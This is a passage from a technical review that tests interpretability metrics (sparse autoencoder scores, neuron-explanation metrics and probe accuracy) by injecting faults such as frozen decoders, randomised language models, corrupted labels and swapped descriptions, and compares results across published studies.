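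Klotz and colleagues conclude that only their own metrics pass the test. But the faults were severe, and the two monosemanticity scores were designed to score single latents, not to be averaged over a whole autoencoder. The new metrics also give conflicting results on finer differences. For TopK autoencoders on the bird images, MATCHScore rose as the dictionary grew to 2,048 latents, while TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply, so at least one of them does not track quality over that range.

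The untrained autoencoder's MATCHScore rose with dictionary size, because having more latents makes it more likely that one will match by chance. The team therefore subtracted the untrained score before comparing dictionaries of different sizes. The same correction could apply to any metric that searches for the best latent, including sparse probing.

### The claim that four groups of metrics are enough

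Gupte and colleagues published their study of pruned models in August 2026, after both audits, but cite neither. They call their four groups of metrics (reconstruction, absorption, SCR and TPP) "jointly sufficient", meaning that if pruning leaves all four intact, every standard analysis based on the autoencoder should still work.

Their own results support part of this. When they removed the smallest half of the weights from Gemma-2-2B, explained variance fell from 0.88 to 0.79, SCR from 0.284 to 0.182 and TPP from 0.045 to 0.013. TPP is very noisy on a single autoencoder, but these figures are averages over 26 layers. If the noise in each layer is similar to what Chanin measured, averaging reduces it to about 0.003, and the drop in TPP is far too large to be chance. The study also used $N = 10$, the setting at which SCR did best in the audit.

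Other results are harder to reconcile with the claim. In Gemma-2-9B, the same pruning lowered explained variance, SCR and TPP, but both absorption scores improved slightly. In Mistral-7B, TPP fell by more than half while SCR stayed at 0.363, and a gentler pruning method raised SCR to 0.381. That model had autoencoders for only three layers, so its SCR values may be noisy. But a user who relied on SCR to check whether interventions still worked would have found nothing wrong.

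None of the four metrics tests whether a latent's description still fits after pruning. Researchers usually label latents once and then reuse the labels, but pruning can change which texts activate a latent. The absorption metric comes closest to testing this, but it covers only the first letters of words. An automated interpretability score would test it directly if it used the old descriptions with the pruned model's activations.

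The audits don't refute the study's main finding, that pruning by weight size does more harm than methods that take activations into account, because the reconstruction metrics alone show it. But preserving the four scores wouldn't prove that an autoencoder still works, because one of them ranks a perfect autoencoder below imperfect ones and another was unrelated to decoder quality at the setting used.

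### Results by fault

The table below gives the results of all four studies. Counts in brackets are the number of comparisons in which the trained autoencoder scored significantly higher. For reduced training, pruning and the image data, the entries show only the direction of the change. The set-ups differ too much to combine the rows into a mutation score for each metric. False-alarm rates are unknown because none of the studies included harmless changes.

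| Fault | Detected | Missed or unclear | Score improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-frozen decoder | Explained variance (6 of 6) | Sparse probing, $k=1$ (2 of 6); RAVEL (0 of 6); automated interpretability | – |
| Frozen decoder | Explained variance (12 of 12); RAVEL (10 of 12); sparse probing, $k=1$ (8 of 12) | – | – |
| Frozen encoder | Explained variance (12 of 12); sparse probing, $k=1$ (11 of 12); RAVEL (10 of 12); automated interpretability | – | – |
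| Decoder shuffled after training | RAVEL; SCR, $N=10$ | Sparse probing; automated interpretability; TPP, $N=10$ | – |
| Random weights, same L0 | Sparse probing; automated interpretability; RAVEL; SCR, $N=10$ | TPP, $N=10$ | – |
| Trained autoencoder in place of the oracle | – | Sparse probing, $k=16$ (close to its ceiling) | SCR, $N=10$ (for 11 of 35) |
| Less training | Explained variance; sparse probing; automated interpretability; RAVEL; TPP, $N=10$ | – | TPP, $N \geq 50$; SCR, $N \geq 50$, and $N=10$ for two of four |
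| Half the target model's weights removed by size (Gemma-2-9B) | Explained variance; SCR and TPP, $N=10$ | – | Absorption |
| Untrained autoencoder for images | MATCHScore; TAPAScore; predictor-based monosemanticity (scenes) | Similarity-based monosemanticity; predictor-based monosemanticity (birds) | CKNNA |

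## Testing SAE metrics with a randomised language model

Pruning removes some of a language model's weights but leaves much of what the model has learned. A more drastic fault replaces the learned weights with random numbers, which makes the model's predictions no better than guesses. The tester then trains a new autoencoder on the random model's activations. The autoencoder itself is sound, but its latents can't reflect anything the model's layers learned. If it scores as highly as an autoencoder trained on the real model, a high score isn't evidence that the latents reflect learned computation.

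Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025; presented at ICLR 2026) ran this experiment in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used five open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK autoencoders on 100 million tokens, using activations from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Each autoencoder had 64 latents per activation dimension and kept 32 active on each token.

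### What each version of the model keeps

A language model first looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token, and its layers then process these vectors. The versions in the study differ in which of these two parts is random.

| Version | Layers | Embeddings | What the activations can still reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned | The text, the embeddings and the learned computation |
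| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Random, with the mean and variance of each learned weight matrix | Learned | Which token is present, and which tokens have similar embeddings |
| Re-randomised, embeddings included | Random, as above | Random, but fixed for each token | Which token is present |
| Step 0 | The model's own starting weights | The starting embeddings, fixed for each token | Which token is present |
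| Control | Learned | New random noise each time a token occurs | Almost nothing about the text |

Even with random embeddings, the word "tasks" gets the same vector wherever it occurs. Each layer adds to the residual stream rather than overwriting it, so that vector is still part of the activation many layers later, where an autoencoder can detect it. The control, by contrast, keeps all the learned layers, but they can't identify words.

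### Similar scores from simpler latents

The study first measured automated interpretability with a variant called fuzzing. The judge, a version of Llama-3.1-70B, receives texts with some tokens marked and classifies whether the marks fit the latent's description. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that the judge ranks a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing scores 0.5.

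Across 100 latents per autoencoder, all three random versions scored much closer to the trained model than to the control. Heap and colleagues show this comparison mainly as curves, but also list scores for some randomly chosen latents of Pythia-6.9B. Five latents from the control scored between 0.46 and 0.57, and sixteen from the trained model averaged 0.85.

Explained variance was also broadly similar for the trained and random models, and often far lower for the control. The pattern held when the team varied the total number of latents and the number of active latents, and when they trained some of the autoencoders on a billion tokens. The loss in text prediction when the reconstruction replaces the activation was unusable as a metric, because a random model predicts text badly with or without the replacement.

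The latents themselves were different. In layer 20 of the 6.9B model with random layers and embeddings, one latent fires on "Stark" in "Starkville", in "Stark Raving Solutions" and in "Tony Stark". It detects a string of letters whatever the string refers to. To measure this, the study computed the entropy of each latent's activation over tokens:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the share of the latent's total activation on its strongest examples that falls on token $v$. A latent that fires only on "Stark" has zero entropy, and one that fires on many different words has high entropy.

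Entropy did separate the trained model from the random ones. It rose from layer to layer in the trained model, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts, but tended to stay low in the random models. Entropy can't serve as a quality score by itself, however, because the control's meaningless latents also had consistently high entropy. The trained model differed in having a group of latents with both high entropy and a high interpretability score, meaning that they fire on many different words and still fit one description.

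The printed examples suggest why the average score hides this difference. Of the sixteen latents from the trained model, the eight from layers 0 to 12 have an average entropy of 0.14 and an average AUROC of 0.92, while the eight from layers 16 to 28 average 0.52 and 0.79. Latents that respond to more varied text seem harder to describe, so a trained model may score lower on the metric because it has the kind of latent that a random model can't produce.

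The study also includes a case where the method itself is faulty. On Pythia-1B, the team trained very small autoencoders with only two latents per dimension and four active at a time. Explained variance fell clearly, but the interpretability score stayed about the same. The score may still be correct, since a small dictionary can leave out most of what the model represents and still consist of latents that are easy to describe. The score did fall sharply in later layers when the autoencoders had trained on only a million tokens, so it can detect some kinds of poor training.

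The first version of the paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The new title presents the result as a finding about metrics rather than autoencoders. The abstract is also more cautious than before, limiting the similarity to "many settings" and calling the common metrics useful but insufficient. That is easier to defend than the new title, which has no such limit, because the entropy results show that trained and random models can be told apart.

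### SAEBench's comparison on Pythia-1B

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the experiment with SAEBench's metrics and got results more favourable to the metrics. They trained TopK autoencoders with about 16,000 latents on layer 10 of the trained Pythia-1B and of its randomly initialised step-0 version, again with 100 million tokens each. The trained model's autoencoders scored significantly higher on most metrics, especially sparse probing and SCR, the test that removes a spurious feature from a biased probe, but only slightly higher on automated interpretability. The random model's autoencoders scored higher on TPP, which tests whether removing a few latents harms one probe and spares related ones.

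These gaps are hard to interpret because the two models contain different information. An ordinary probe reached 94% accuracy on the trained model and 84% on the random one, so some of the gap in sparse probing would appear however good the autoencoders were. A fairer test compares each autoencoder with a direct reading of its own model's activations. On the random model, the autoencoders did about as well as the direct reading or worse, which suggests they had not isolated the concepts being tested.

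Reconstruction has a similar problem. SAEBench measured how far the model's predictions move, as a KL divergence $D$, when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and compared this with setting the activation to zero:

$$\text{score} = \frac{D_{\text{zero}} - D_{\text{SAE}}}{D_{\text{zero}}}$$

The trained model had the higher score even though its $D_{\text{SAE}}$ was also higher. For example, a hypothetical trained model with a $D_{\text{zero}}$ of 8 and a $D_{\text{SAE}}$ of 0.4 would score 0.95. A random model with values of 0.02 and 0.005 would score only 0.75, although the reconstruction hardly disturbs it. A random model's predictions carry so little information that a reconstruction has little to preserve.

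For TPP, Karvonen and colleagues warn that the comparison is misleading because the random model's probes start from a much lower accuracy. This is a good reason to distrust the result, but it doesn't obviously explain its direction. A probe that starts lower has less accuracy to lose, which should reduce the score, though a weak probe may also be easier to disrupt. Probes on a random model may also identify each class by a few distinctive words, so that removing the latents for those words harms only one probe. Neither explanation has been tested. TPP was also the noisiest metric in Chanin's audit, so the reversal is weak evidence.

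### What could explain the disagreement

The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions suggest. Automated interpretability is the only test of meaning that both ran, and "similar" and "slightly higher" may describe the same result on that test. If scores vary as much within each layer as the printed examples do, comparing 100 latents with 100 others would not detect a gap smaller than about 0.02. SAEBench's default of 1,000 latents would be enough to detect a gap a third as large.

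SAEBench's scale also makes gaps between scores look small. Its judge sees 14 texts per latent, 10 of them random, so a judge who always answers "no" is right about 71% of the time. Only the range from about 0.7 to 1 can therefore reflect the quality of a description. Chanin's autoencoder with random weights scored 0.694, close to the score for always answering "no".

| Difference | Heap and colleagues | Karvonen and colleagues | Could it explain the disagreement? |
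|---|---|---|---|
| Metrics | Reconstruction, automated interpretability, entropy | KL score, automated interpretability, sparse probing, SCR, TPP | Probably the main reason, but untested: neither team ran the other's full set |
| Task for the judge | Fuzzing, later also detection | Detection | Partly tested, and unlikely |
| Randomisation | Three schemes | Step 0 only | Untested for sparse probing and SCR |
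| Layer | Every second layer of Pythia-1B | Layer 10 | Unlikely for automated interpretability; untested for the rest |
| Model size | 70M to 6.9B | 1B | Not by itself, since both used Pythia-1B |
| Dictionary size on Pythia-1B | About 131,000 latents | About 16,000 | Partly tested for automated interpretability; untested for the rest |
| Judge model | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4o-mini | Untested |

Karvonen and colleagues suggested that the judge's task might be partly responsible. SAEBench uses the detection form of the test, in which no tokens are marked. The latest version of Heap and colleagues' paper adds detection scores for all five model sizes, and the scores are again similar for the trained and random models. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, also found that autoencoders for a random GPT-2 can reach high detection scores.

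Dictionary size is a more interesting candidate. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a dictionary of 131,000 latents has room for one latent per token, while one of 16,000 does not. Single-token latents would be very easy to describe. But the very small autoencoders on Pythia-1B kept high interpretability scores with only about 4,000 latents, so a lack of room doesn't seem to lower this score. It might still lower sparse probing scores on a random model.

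### Real structure or an artefact

One reading of these results is that the metrics fail. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which standard brain-scan analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper counts explanations of random networks, and similar results for probes and saliency maps, as the same kind of error. It proposes that researchers compare every finding with what the same method finds in randomised networks. By that standard, an AUROC well above 0.5 is not impressive if random networks reach it too.

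On the other reading, nothing has gone wrong. Text has structure before any model processes it, because a few of many possible words occur in each passage. Heap and colleagues show with a simple model why random layers would pass this structure on. Let $z$ be a list of features, most of them near zero, and let the input be $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where the columns of $D$ are the features' directions and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

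$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

The same sparse features are present, with new directions $WD$. An autoencoder that finds them has found real features. For example, a latent for the word "tasks" in a random network does detect that word.

This argument covers only a single matrix multiplication, but real layers also apply nonlinear functions. In a further experiment, the team passed synthetic data through a small random network with one such function. Some inputs were built from sparse features, and others were structureless Gaussian inputs with the same mean and spread. Autoencoders could represent the structured inputs with far fewer active latents than the Gaussian ones, but the difference was much smaller after the random network. Random layers may therefore create some apparent sparsity of their own, which would be an artefact in the strict sense and would affect explained variance at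 a given L0. This sparsity is less likely to explain the interpretability scores, which depend on latents matching something in the text. The team leaves open which effect dominates in random language models.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained many autoencoders, each from different random starting weights, on the same activations. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other autoencoders contained a similar decoder direction. With their standard TopK design, 52% of the latents for a trained GPT-2 were stable and 10% reappeared in almost no other run. For a random GPT-2, far fewer latents were stable. If random networks passed on one clear direction per word, repeated training should find many of the same directions. But GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and these dictionaries had 16,384 latents, so different runs may have learned different words or mixtures of words. The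 instability therefore doesn't prove that the structure is an artefact.

Stability detects random weights well, but it may rank reasonable designs badly. On the trained GPT-2, older ReLU autoencoders had 81% stable latents despite explaining less variance than TopK autoencoders (0.83 versus 0.89).

If a metric doesn't detect the randomisation, whether it has failed depends on what researchers infer from it. Suppose someone uses a high score to claim that a latent responds to a describable pattern in text. This is true of many latents in a random network, so their high scores are correct. But if the claim is that the model has learned a concept, or uses it to compute an answer, the random network is a counterexample and the score can't support the claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists this mismatch between what someone measures and what they claim as one kind of failure. The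 mismatch matters in practice because researchers train autoencoders mainly to learn about models, not text.

### Controls that would separate the readings

Comparing the two re-randomised versions shows what the learned embeddings contribute, because both have random layers and only one keeps those embeddings. Their interpretability scores were similar, so a fixed vector for each token seems to be enough for a high score, whether or not similar words have similar vectors. The control supports this, because its scores fell to chance when tokens lost their fixed vectors, even though every learned layer was intact.

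Comparing the trained model with the randomised version that keeps its embeddings is a better test of what the layers learned, because both models start from the same vectors for the same text. SAEBench compared the trained model with step 0, which differs in both its embeddings and its layers. The large gap it found in sparse probing could therefore come partly from the embeddings. Learned embeddings may already place "dentist" near "dental", which would help a single latent recognise a profession even if the layers above were untrained.

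Nobody appears to have run sparse probing or SCR on the randomised model that keeps its trained embeddings. If its scores were still below the trained model's, the gap would probably come from the learned layers, whereas matching scores would point to the embeddings. Random layers also add noise that could hide information in the embeddings, so the test needs a second baseline, an autoencoder trained directly on the embeddings. Randomising only the layers above a chosen depth would show where a score begins to depend on what the layers have learned.

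## Testing scores for text explanations of neurons and latents

A latent gets a high automated interpretability score only if it responds to something describable and its description fits. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations* points out that the usual procedure makes these two conditions hard to separate, so a low score may come from a bad latent or from a bad description of a good one. Fault injection can isolate the effect of a bad description. The tester damages the description, leaves the neuron or latent unchanged, and checks whether the score falls.

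### Two vectors and a metric

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) showed that most scores for text descriptions have the same form. One vector, $a$, records how strongly the neuron fires on each test input. A second vector, $c$, records whether the described concept is present in each input, according to existing labels, human raters or a language model. A metric compares $a$ with $c$. This framework, NeuronEval, covers 19 earlier studies and 18 metrics. It applies only to descriptions of what makes a neuron fire, so descriptions of what the neuron does to the model's output need a different test.

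Many of the metrics first reduce both vectors to yes or no. If $F$ is the set of inputs on which the neuron fires and $C$ the set that contains the concept, then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|F \cap C|}{|F|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|F \cap C|}{|C|}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|F \cap C|}{|F \cup C|}$$

NeuronEval treats the description as a prediction of when the neuron fires, so recall is the share of firing inputs that contain the concept. The worked example with two features treated the latent as a detector of the concept, which swaps precision and recall. F1 and IoU (intersection over union) are the same either way.

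Suppose we test a neuron on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and it fires only on the dogs and the cat. The right description is "pet".

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" gets a perfect recall score, and "dog" and "cat" both get perfect precision scores. In a very common human evaluation, raters see the inputs that activate a neuron most and judge whether the description fits them. This amounts to measuring recall, so it doesn't test whether the neuron stays inactive for other animals, such as bears.

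### Deleting and adding labels

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two faults. The missing-labels fault sets each positive entry of $c$ to zero with probability 0.5, which imitates a description that is too specific. The extra-labels fault imitates one that is too general. It keeps all the positive entries and turns each of the others positive with probability

$$\frac{\lVert c \rVert_1}{n - \lVert c \rVert_1}$$

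where $n$ is the number of inputs, so that the number of positive labels doubles on average.

They rescaled every metric to run from 0 to 1 and computed $\Delta s(k)$, the average change in the score of neuron $k$ over random draws of the fault. Their summary figure, which they call Decrease Acc, is the share of neurons whose score falls by more than 0.001:

$$\text{Decrease Acc} = \frac{1}{|K|} \sum_{k \in K} \mathbf{1}\left[\Delta s(k) < -0.001\right]$$

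This is a mutation score for one kind of fault, counted over neurons. A metric passes if the score exceeds 90% for both faults, on both real and simulated neurons. The real neurons came from eight settings in vision and language models and included hidden neurons, output neurons and probes. The best available label for a hidden neuron may fit badly, so deleting half of it might do little harm. Simulated neurons avoid this problem because they fire exactly when the concept is present, so both faults always make the description worse.

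The table gives the results on real neurons for 14 of the 18 metrics.

| Metric | Missing labels detected | Extra labels detected | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Pass |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Pass |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Pass |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Pass |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | Fail |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | Fail |
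| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | Fail |
| Correlation, top-and-random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fail |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fail |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | Fail |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% | Fail |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fail |
| Spearman correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% | Fail |

AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. AUC is the probability that a firing input has a higher concept value than a silent one, and inverse AUC swaps the roles of the two vectors. Of the 18 metrics, only the first five in the table pass, two give inconclusive results, and eleven fail.

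Random labels are a crude model of a bad description. Describing a pet neuron as "animal" wrongly adds labels to pictures of bears and monkeys, but not to pictures of cars. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the test on an image classifier using categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy. Instead of adding labels at random, they used the smallest category above each concept, and instead of deleting labels at random, they used the largest category below it. The same metrics passed as with random labels, but some detection rates changed a lot. Balanced accuracy detected 65% of the real broader categories and none of the random ones, probably because a real category can be far more than twice as large as the concept.

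### Why rare features defeat some metrics

Take a neuron that fires on a share $\gamma$ of inputs and a description that matches it perfectly. After the extra-labels fault, the concept is supposedly present in $2\gamma$ of the inputs, of which the neuron fires on half, so IoU falls from 1 to

$$\frac{\gamma}{2\gamma} = 0.5$$

whatever the value of $\gamma$. In AUC, a tie between a firing input and a silent one counts as half. Every firing input still has the label 1. Among the silent inputs, a share $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ now has the label 1 as well and produces ties, so

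$$\text{AUC} = 1 - \frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)}$$

For a neuron that fires on half the inputs, this is a large drop. At $\gamma = 0.001$ it is 0.0005. (The paper's simulation gives 0.0008, which is also below the margin.)

For example, if the neuron fires on 100 of 100,000 inputs, the missing-labels fault leaves 50 correct labels, and the extra-labels fault adds 100 wrong ones.

| Metric | Perfect description | Half the labels missing | Twice the labels |
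|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
| Mean activation difference | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |

AUC divides the 100 wrong labels by the 99,900 silent inputs, so they barely change the score. Accuracy counts the silent inputs as successes, so it is always close to 1. Mean activation difference, the average activation with the concept minus the average without it, misses lost labels rather than wrong ones, because the 50 firing inputs that lost their labels are averaged with 99,900 silent ones. IoU and F1 don't use the number of inputs that are both silent and unlabelled, so they don't become less sensitive to these errors when the concept is rare.

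Doubling the labels lowers accuracy by 0.001, which is exactly the margin, so a small change in the cutoff could change the verdict. In a classifier trained on ImageNet, where a typical class covers about 0.1% of the images, accuracy detected the extra labels for 16% of neurons when the fault added a third more labels, 63% when it doubled them and 99.9% when it tripled them. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest a stricter definition, under which a metric passes if its drop stays above some fixed size however rare the concept is. Accuracy fails this test for any cutoff because its drop shrinks to zero along with $\gamma$.

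Sparse autoencoders are the worst case because their training pushes latents to fire rarely. In the Gemma autoencoders with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, the average latent fires on 0.2% of tokens. A description that covers twice as many tokens as it should would lower the AUC for such a latent by about 0.001, and many latents fire less often than that.

### Test inputs chosen for their strong activations

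A random sample of inputs contains few or no examples of a rare feature, so researchers often take half of the test inputs from those with the strongest activations and the other half at random. OpenAI's 2023 project to describe GPT-2's neurons with GPT-4 used this top-and-random sampling. Correlation, the best metric in the table, fails with this sampling.

Oikarinen and colleagues drew 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 at random. With $\gamma = 0.001$, the extra-labels fault puts wrong labels on about one input in a thousand. The chance that the random half contains any of them is

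$$1 - 0.999^{25} \approx 0.025$$

and in the remaining 97.5% of cases the sample is almost always identical to one without the fault. In the simulation, correlation detected the fault 2.7% of the time.

SAEBench's automated interpretability score has a similar weakness. Its judge sees ten random text windows but only two with the strongest activations and two drawn in proportion to activation, according to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), and the score is plain accuracy. Suppose a latent's concept occurs in 1% of windows and its description fits twice as many. The description would wrongly fit an average of 0.1 of the ten random windows, which lowers the score by $0.1/14 \approx 0.007$. A description that covers only half of what the latent responds to would miss two of the four activating windows and lower the score by $2/14 \approx 0.14$, twenty times as much.

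This bias matters more because automatic descriptions of autoencoder latents tend to be too broad, according to *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025). EleutherAI, a research group that maintains widely used scoring software, gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" only in certain contexts. A judge given only the description "stop" can mark the word everywhere and still achieve a high correlation.

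Labelling every input would remove the bias, but it is expensive. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, put the cost at about $600 for one neuron and one description with three raters per image. They instead sample some images more often than others and weight each image $x$ by $p(x)/q(x)$, where $p(x)$ is its probability under uniform sampling and $q(x)$ is its probability under theirs. This weighting keeps the expected result the same. An image-text model that takes little compute guesses which images contain the concept, so that the sample includes some that fit the description but don't activate the neuron. The method matched the accuracy of uniform sampling with about 30 times fewer labels.

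The study also shows that metrics that detect extra labels are sensitive to rater errors. Its paid raters were wrong 13% of the time. If a concept appears in one image out of 1,000, a single rater will mistakenly mark about 130 of the others, and a correct description will get a very low correlation. Recall on the strongest activations largely avoids this problem, which may be partly why people use it. Combining several ratings per image, as the study does, is a better remedy.

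Some image benchmarks have the opposite bias. CoSy, as *LINE* (2026) describes it, generates pictures of the concept in a neuron's description and compares the neuron's response to them with its response to ordinary photographs. Photographs that happen to show the concept count as negatives, so the benchmark has missing labels. CoSy's two scores are the mean activation difference and what NeuronEval calls inverse AUC. Oikarinen and colleagues note that insensitivity to missing labels is useful here, but it also means that the scores can't penalise a description for being too narrow.

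### Neurons with known concepts

Passing the label tests is a minimum requirement, so Oikarinen and colleagues also checked whether the metrics that pass are better at recognising correct descriptions. They used neurons whose function they knew, mainly the output neurons of classifiers. They scored every pairing of a neuron with a concept and measured how consistently the correct pairs ranked above the rest. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores close to 0. Most wrong pairs give a neuron a concept that belongs to another neuron, so the check in effect swaps descriptions on a large scale.

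Correlation scored highest at 0.877, followed by cosine similarity at 0.867, AUPRC at 0.841, and F1 and IoU at 0.814 each. All the metrics that failed the label tests scored lower. Recall scored 0.672, and correlation with top-and-random sampling scored only 0.661. This is good evidence that the label tests predict something useful, but some failing metrics came close to F1 and IoU. A variant of balanced accuracy scored 0.809, the highest among them, and precision scored 0.804. The paper also acknowledges that output neurons may be tidier than hidden ones.

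Cosine similarity did well in both checks, but it has a defect that shows up only under a harmless change, such as adding 1 to all of a neuron's activations. This addition makes no functional difference, since the next layer can subtract it. In a bird classifier, it left every other metric's result unchanged, while cosine similarity fell from 0.90 to 0.04. (The paper's text gives 0.99 and 0.01 for the same experiment.) With a large constant added, a neuron has high cosine similarity to any concept that is nearly always present. Correlation is the same formula with the average subtracted first, so there is little reason to prefer cosine similarity. The problem is much smaller for latents that are exactly zero when inactive, as in ReLU and TopK autoencoders.

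### Swapping and rewording the descriptions

The label tests start with correct labels and damage them directly. In practice, a language model judge has to read the description and work out where the concept occurs, and even an excellent metric doesn't help if the judge does this badly. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) tested this step by giving each latent another latent's description. The judge used the description to predict the latent's activation on every token, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

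| Judge and material | Own description | Another's description |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, 49 latents of GPT-2 small | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, same latents | 0.194 | 0.019 |
| Jev, 400 neurons of GPT-2 XL | 0.197 | 0.017 |

Jev is a commercial model that chooses from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Both judges clearly detected the swap, but two smaller open models of the same type as Jev did not. Their scores on the 400 neurons were close to zero and indistinguishable from their scores with swapped descriptions, although they were computed with the same correlation that passes every label test. The judge is part of the metric, so a tester has to repeat the swap whenever the judge changes.

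Chen also found that a judge can infer the answers in some test sets without reading the description. In the fuzzing tests on Neuronpedia, a public website of latents and their descriptions, the software marked an average of 3.6 tokens in texts where the latent didn't fire and 1.9 in texts where it did. A rule that only counts marks, given the number on the texts where the latent didn't fire, achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models. A simpler counting rule that wasn't given that number still outperformed the language models on 500 new latents, by 0.902 to 0.844. Swapping descriptions can't change the score of such a rule, so its mutation score for this fault is zero.

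However, the language models may not have exploited the marks. When Chen gave the silent texts marks that followed the same pattern as the others, the counting rule dropped to chance, but the score of Llama-3.1-70B, one of the original judges, changed by only 0.001. Published fuzzing scores may therefore still be right, but a high score is weak evidence for a description until someone compares it with the score of the best rule that ignores the description.

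Top-and-random samples contain a similar clue. In OpenAI's data, a prediction based only on each passage's average activation would score 0.288, well above the 0.160 that GPT-4 achieved with the descriptions. So a description that identifies the right passages but the wrong words in them could score well. Chen recommends reporting separately how well a judge ranks tokens within a passage.

If a judge detects swapped descriptions, its score depends on the description, but many users want to know more than that. Korznikov and colleagues' partly frozen autoencoders scored close to trained ones, so a description can fit a latent even when training barely influenced its direction. Swapping descriptions also introduces a large error, whereas replacing "dog" with "animal" in a description would test whether the judge detects the milder kind that automatic descriptions tend to contain.

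Rewording a description without changing its meaning is the matching harmless change. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* varied only the wording and measured the share of variation in scores that came from lasting differences between latents. A share of 1 would mean that rewording had no effect on the scores.

| Score | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation (predicting each token's activation) | 0.86 | 0.93 |
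| Detection (choosing the texts that activate the latent) | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Fuzzing | 0.24 | 0.27 |

Rewording a description should have little effect on its score, and this mostly holds for simulation and detection. For fuzzing, about three quarters of the variation in scores came from something other than the latent. Part of this could be the judge's randomness, and the latent's share also falls when latents differ little in quality. Either way, a drop in the fuzzing score after an edit is poor evidence that the edit made the description worse.

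## Testing probe accuracy with false labels and random networks

Scoring a probe requires only labelled examples, not a text description or a judge. Researchers use high probe accuracy to support three different claims, and each claim needs a different fault to test it.

| Claim | Fault | If accuracy supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The activations contain the information | Replace the labels with false ones | Accuracy falls to chance |
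| Training put the information there | Randomise the target model's weights and train a new probe | Accuracy falls |
| The model uses the information | Damage the layers that would use it | Accuracy falls |

Accuracy always misses the fault in the last row. A probe on layer 10 reads only what the first ten layers computed, so a tester could destroy every later layer without changing the score. To show that a model uses the information a probe finds, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that success at detecting deception does not guarantee success at controlling it.

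### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worked out how to use false labels as a test. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, with probes that read a word's part of speech from its activation. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one random tag out of 45. If "walk" drew the tag for plural nouns, every "walk" in the training and test sentences had that tag, whether it was a verb or a noun. They then trained the same kind of probe on these labels and computed

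$$\text{selectivity} = A_{\text{real}} - A_{\text{control}}$$

where $A$ is accuracy on new sentences. The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
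| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% on the real task and less than five points lower when trained on meaningless labels, so its accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. This small gap, called selectivity, shows that the probe could have memorised words on the real task, not that it did. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, didn't reliably increase selectivity, but shrinking the hidden layer did, while barely reducing accuracy on the real task.

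For a modern language model, the tester has to decide which shortcut the random labels should follow. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer when patched into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. All 50 probes beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they had learned more than position.

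### Why a fresh shuffle tests less

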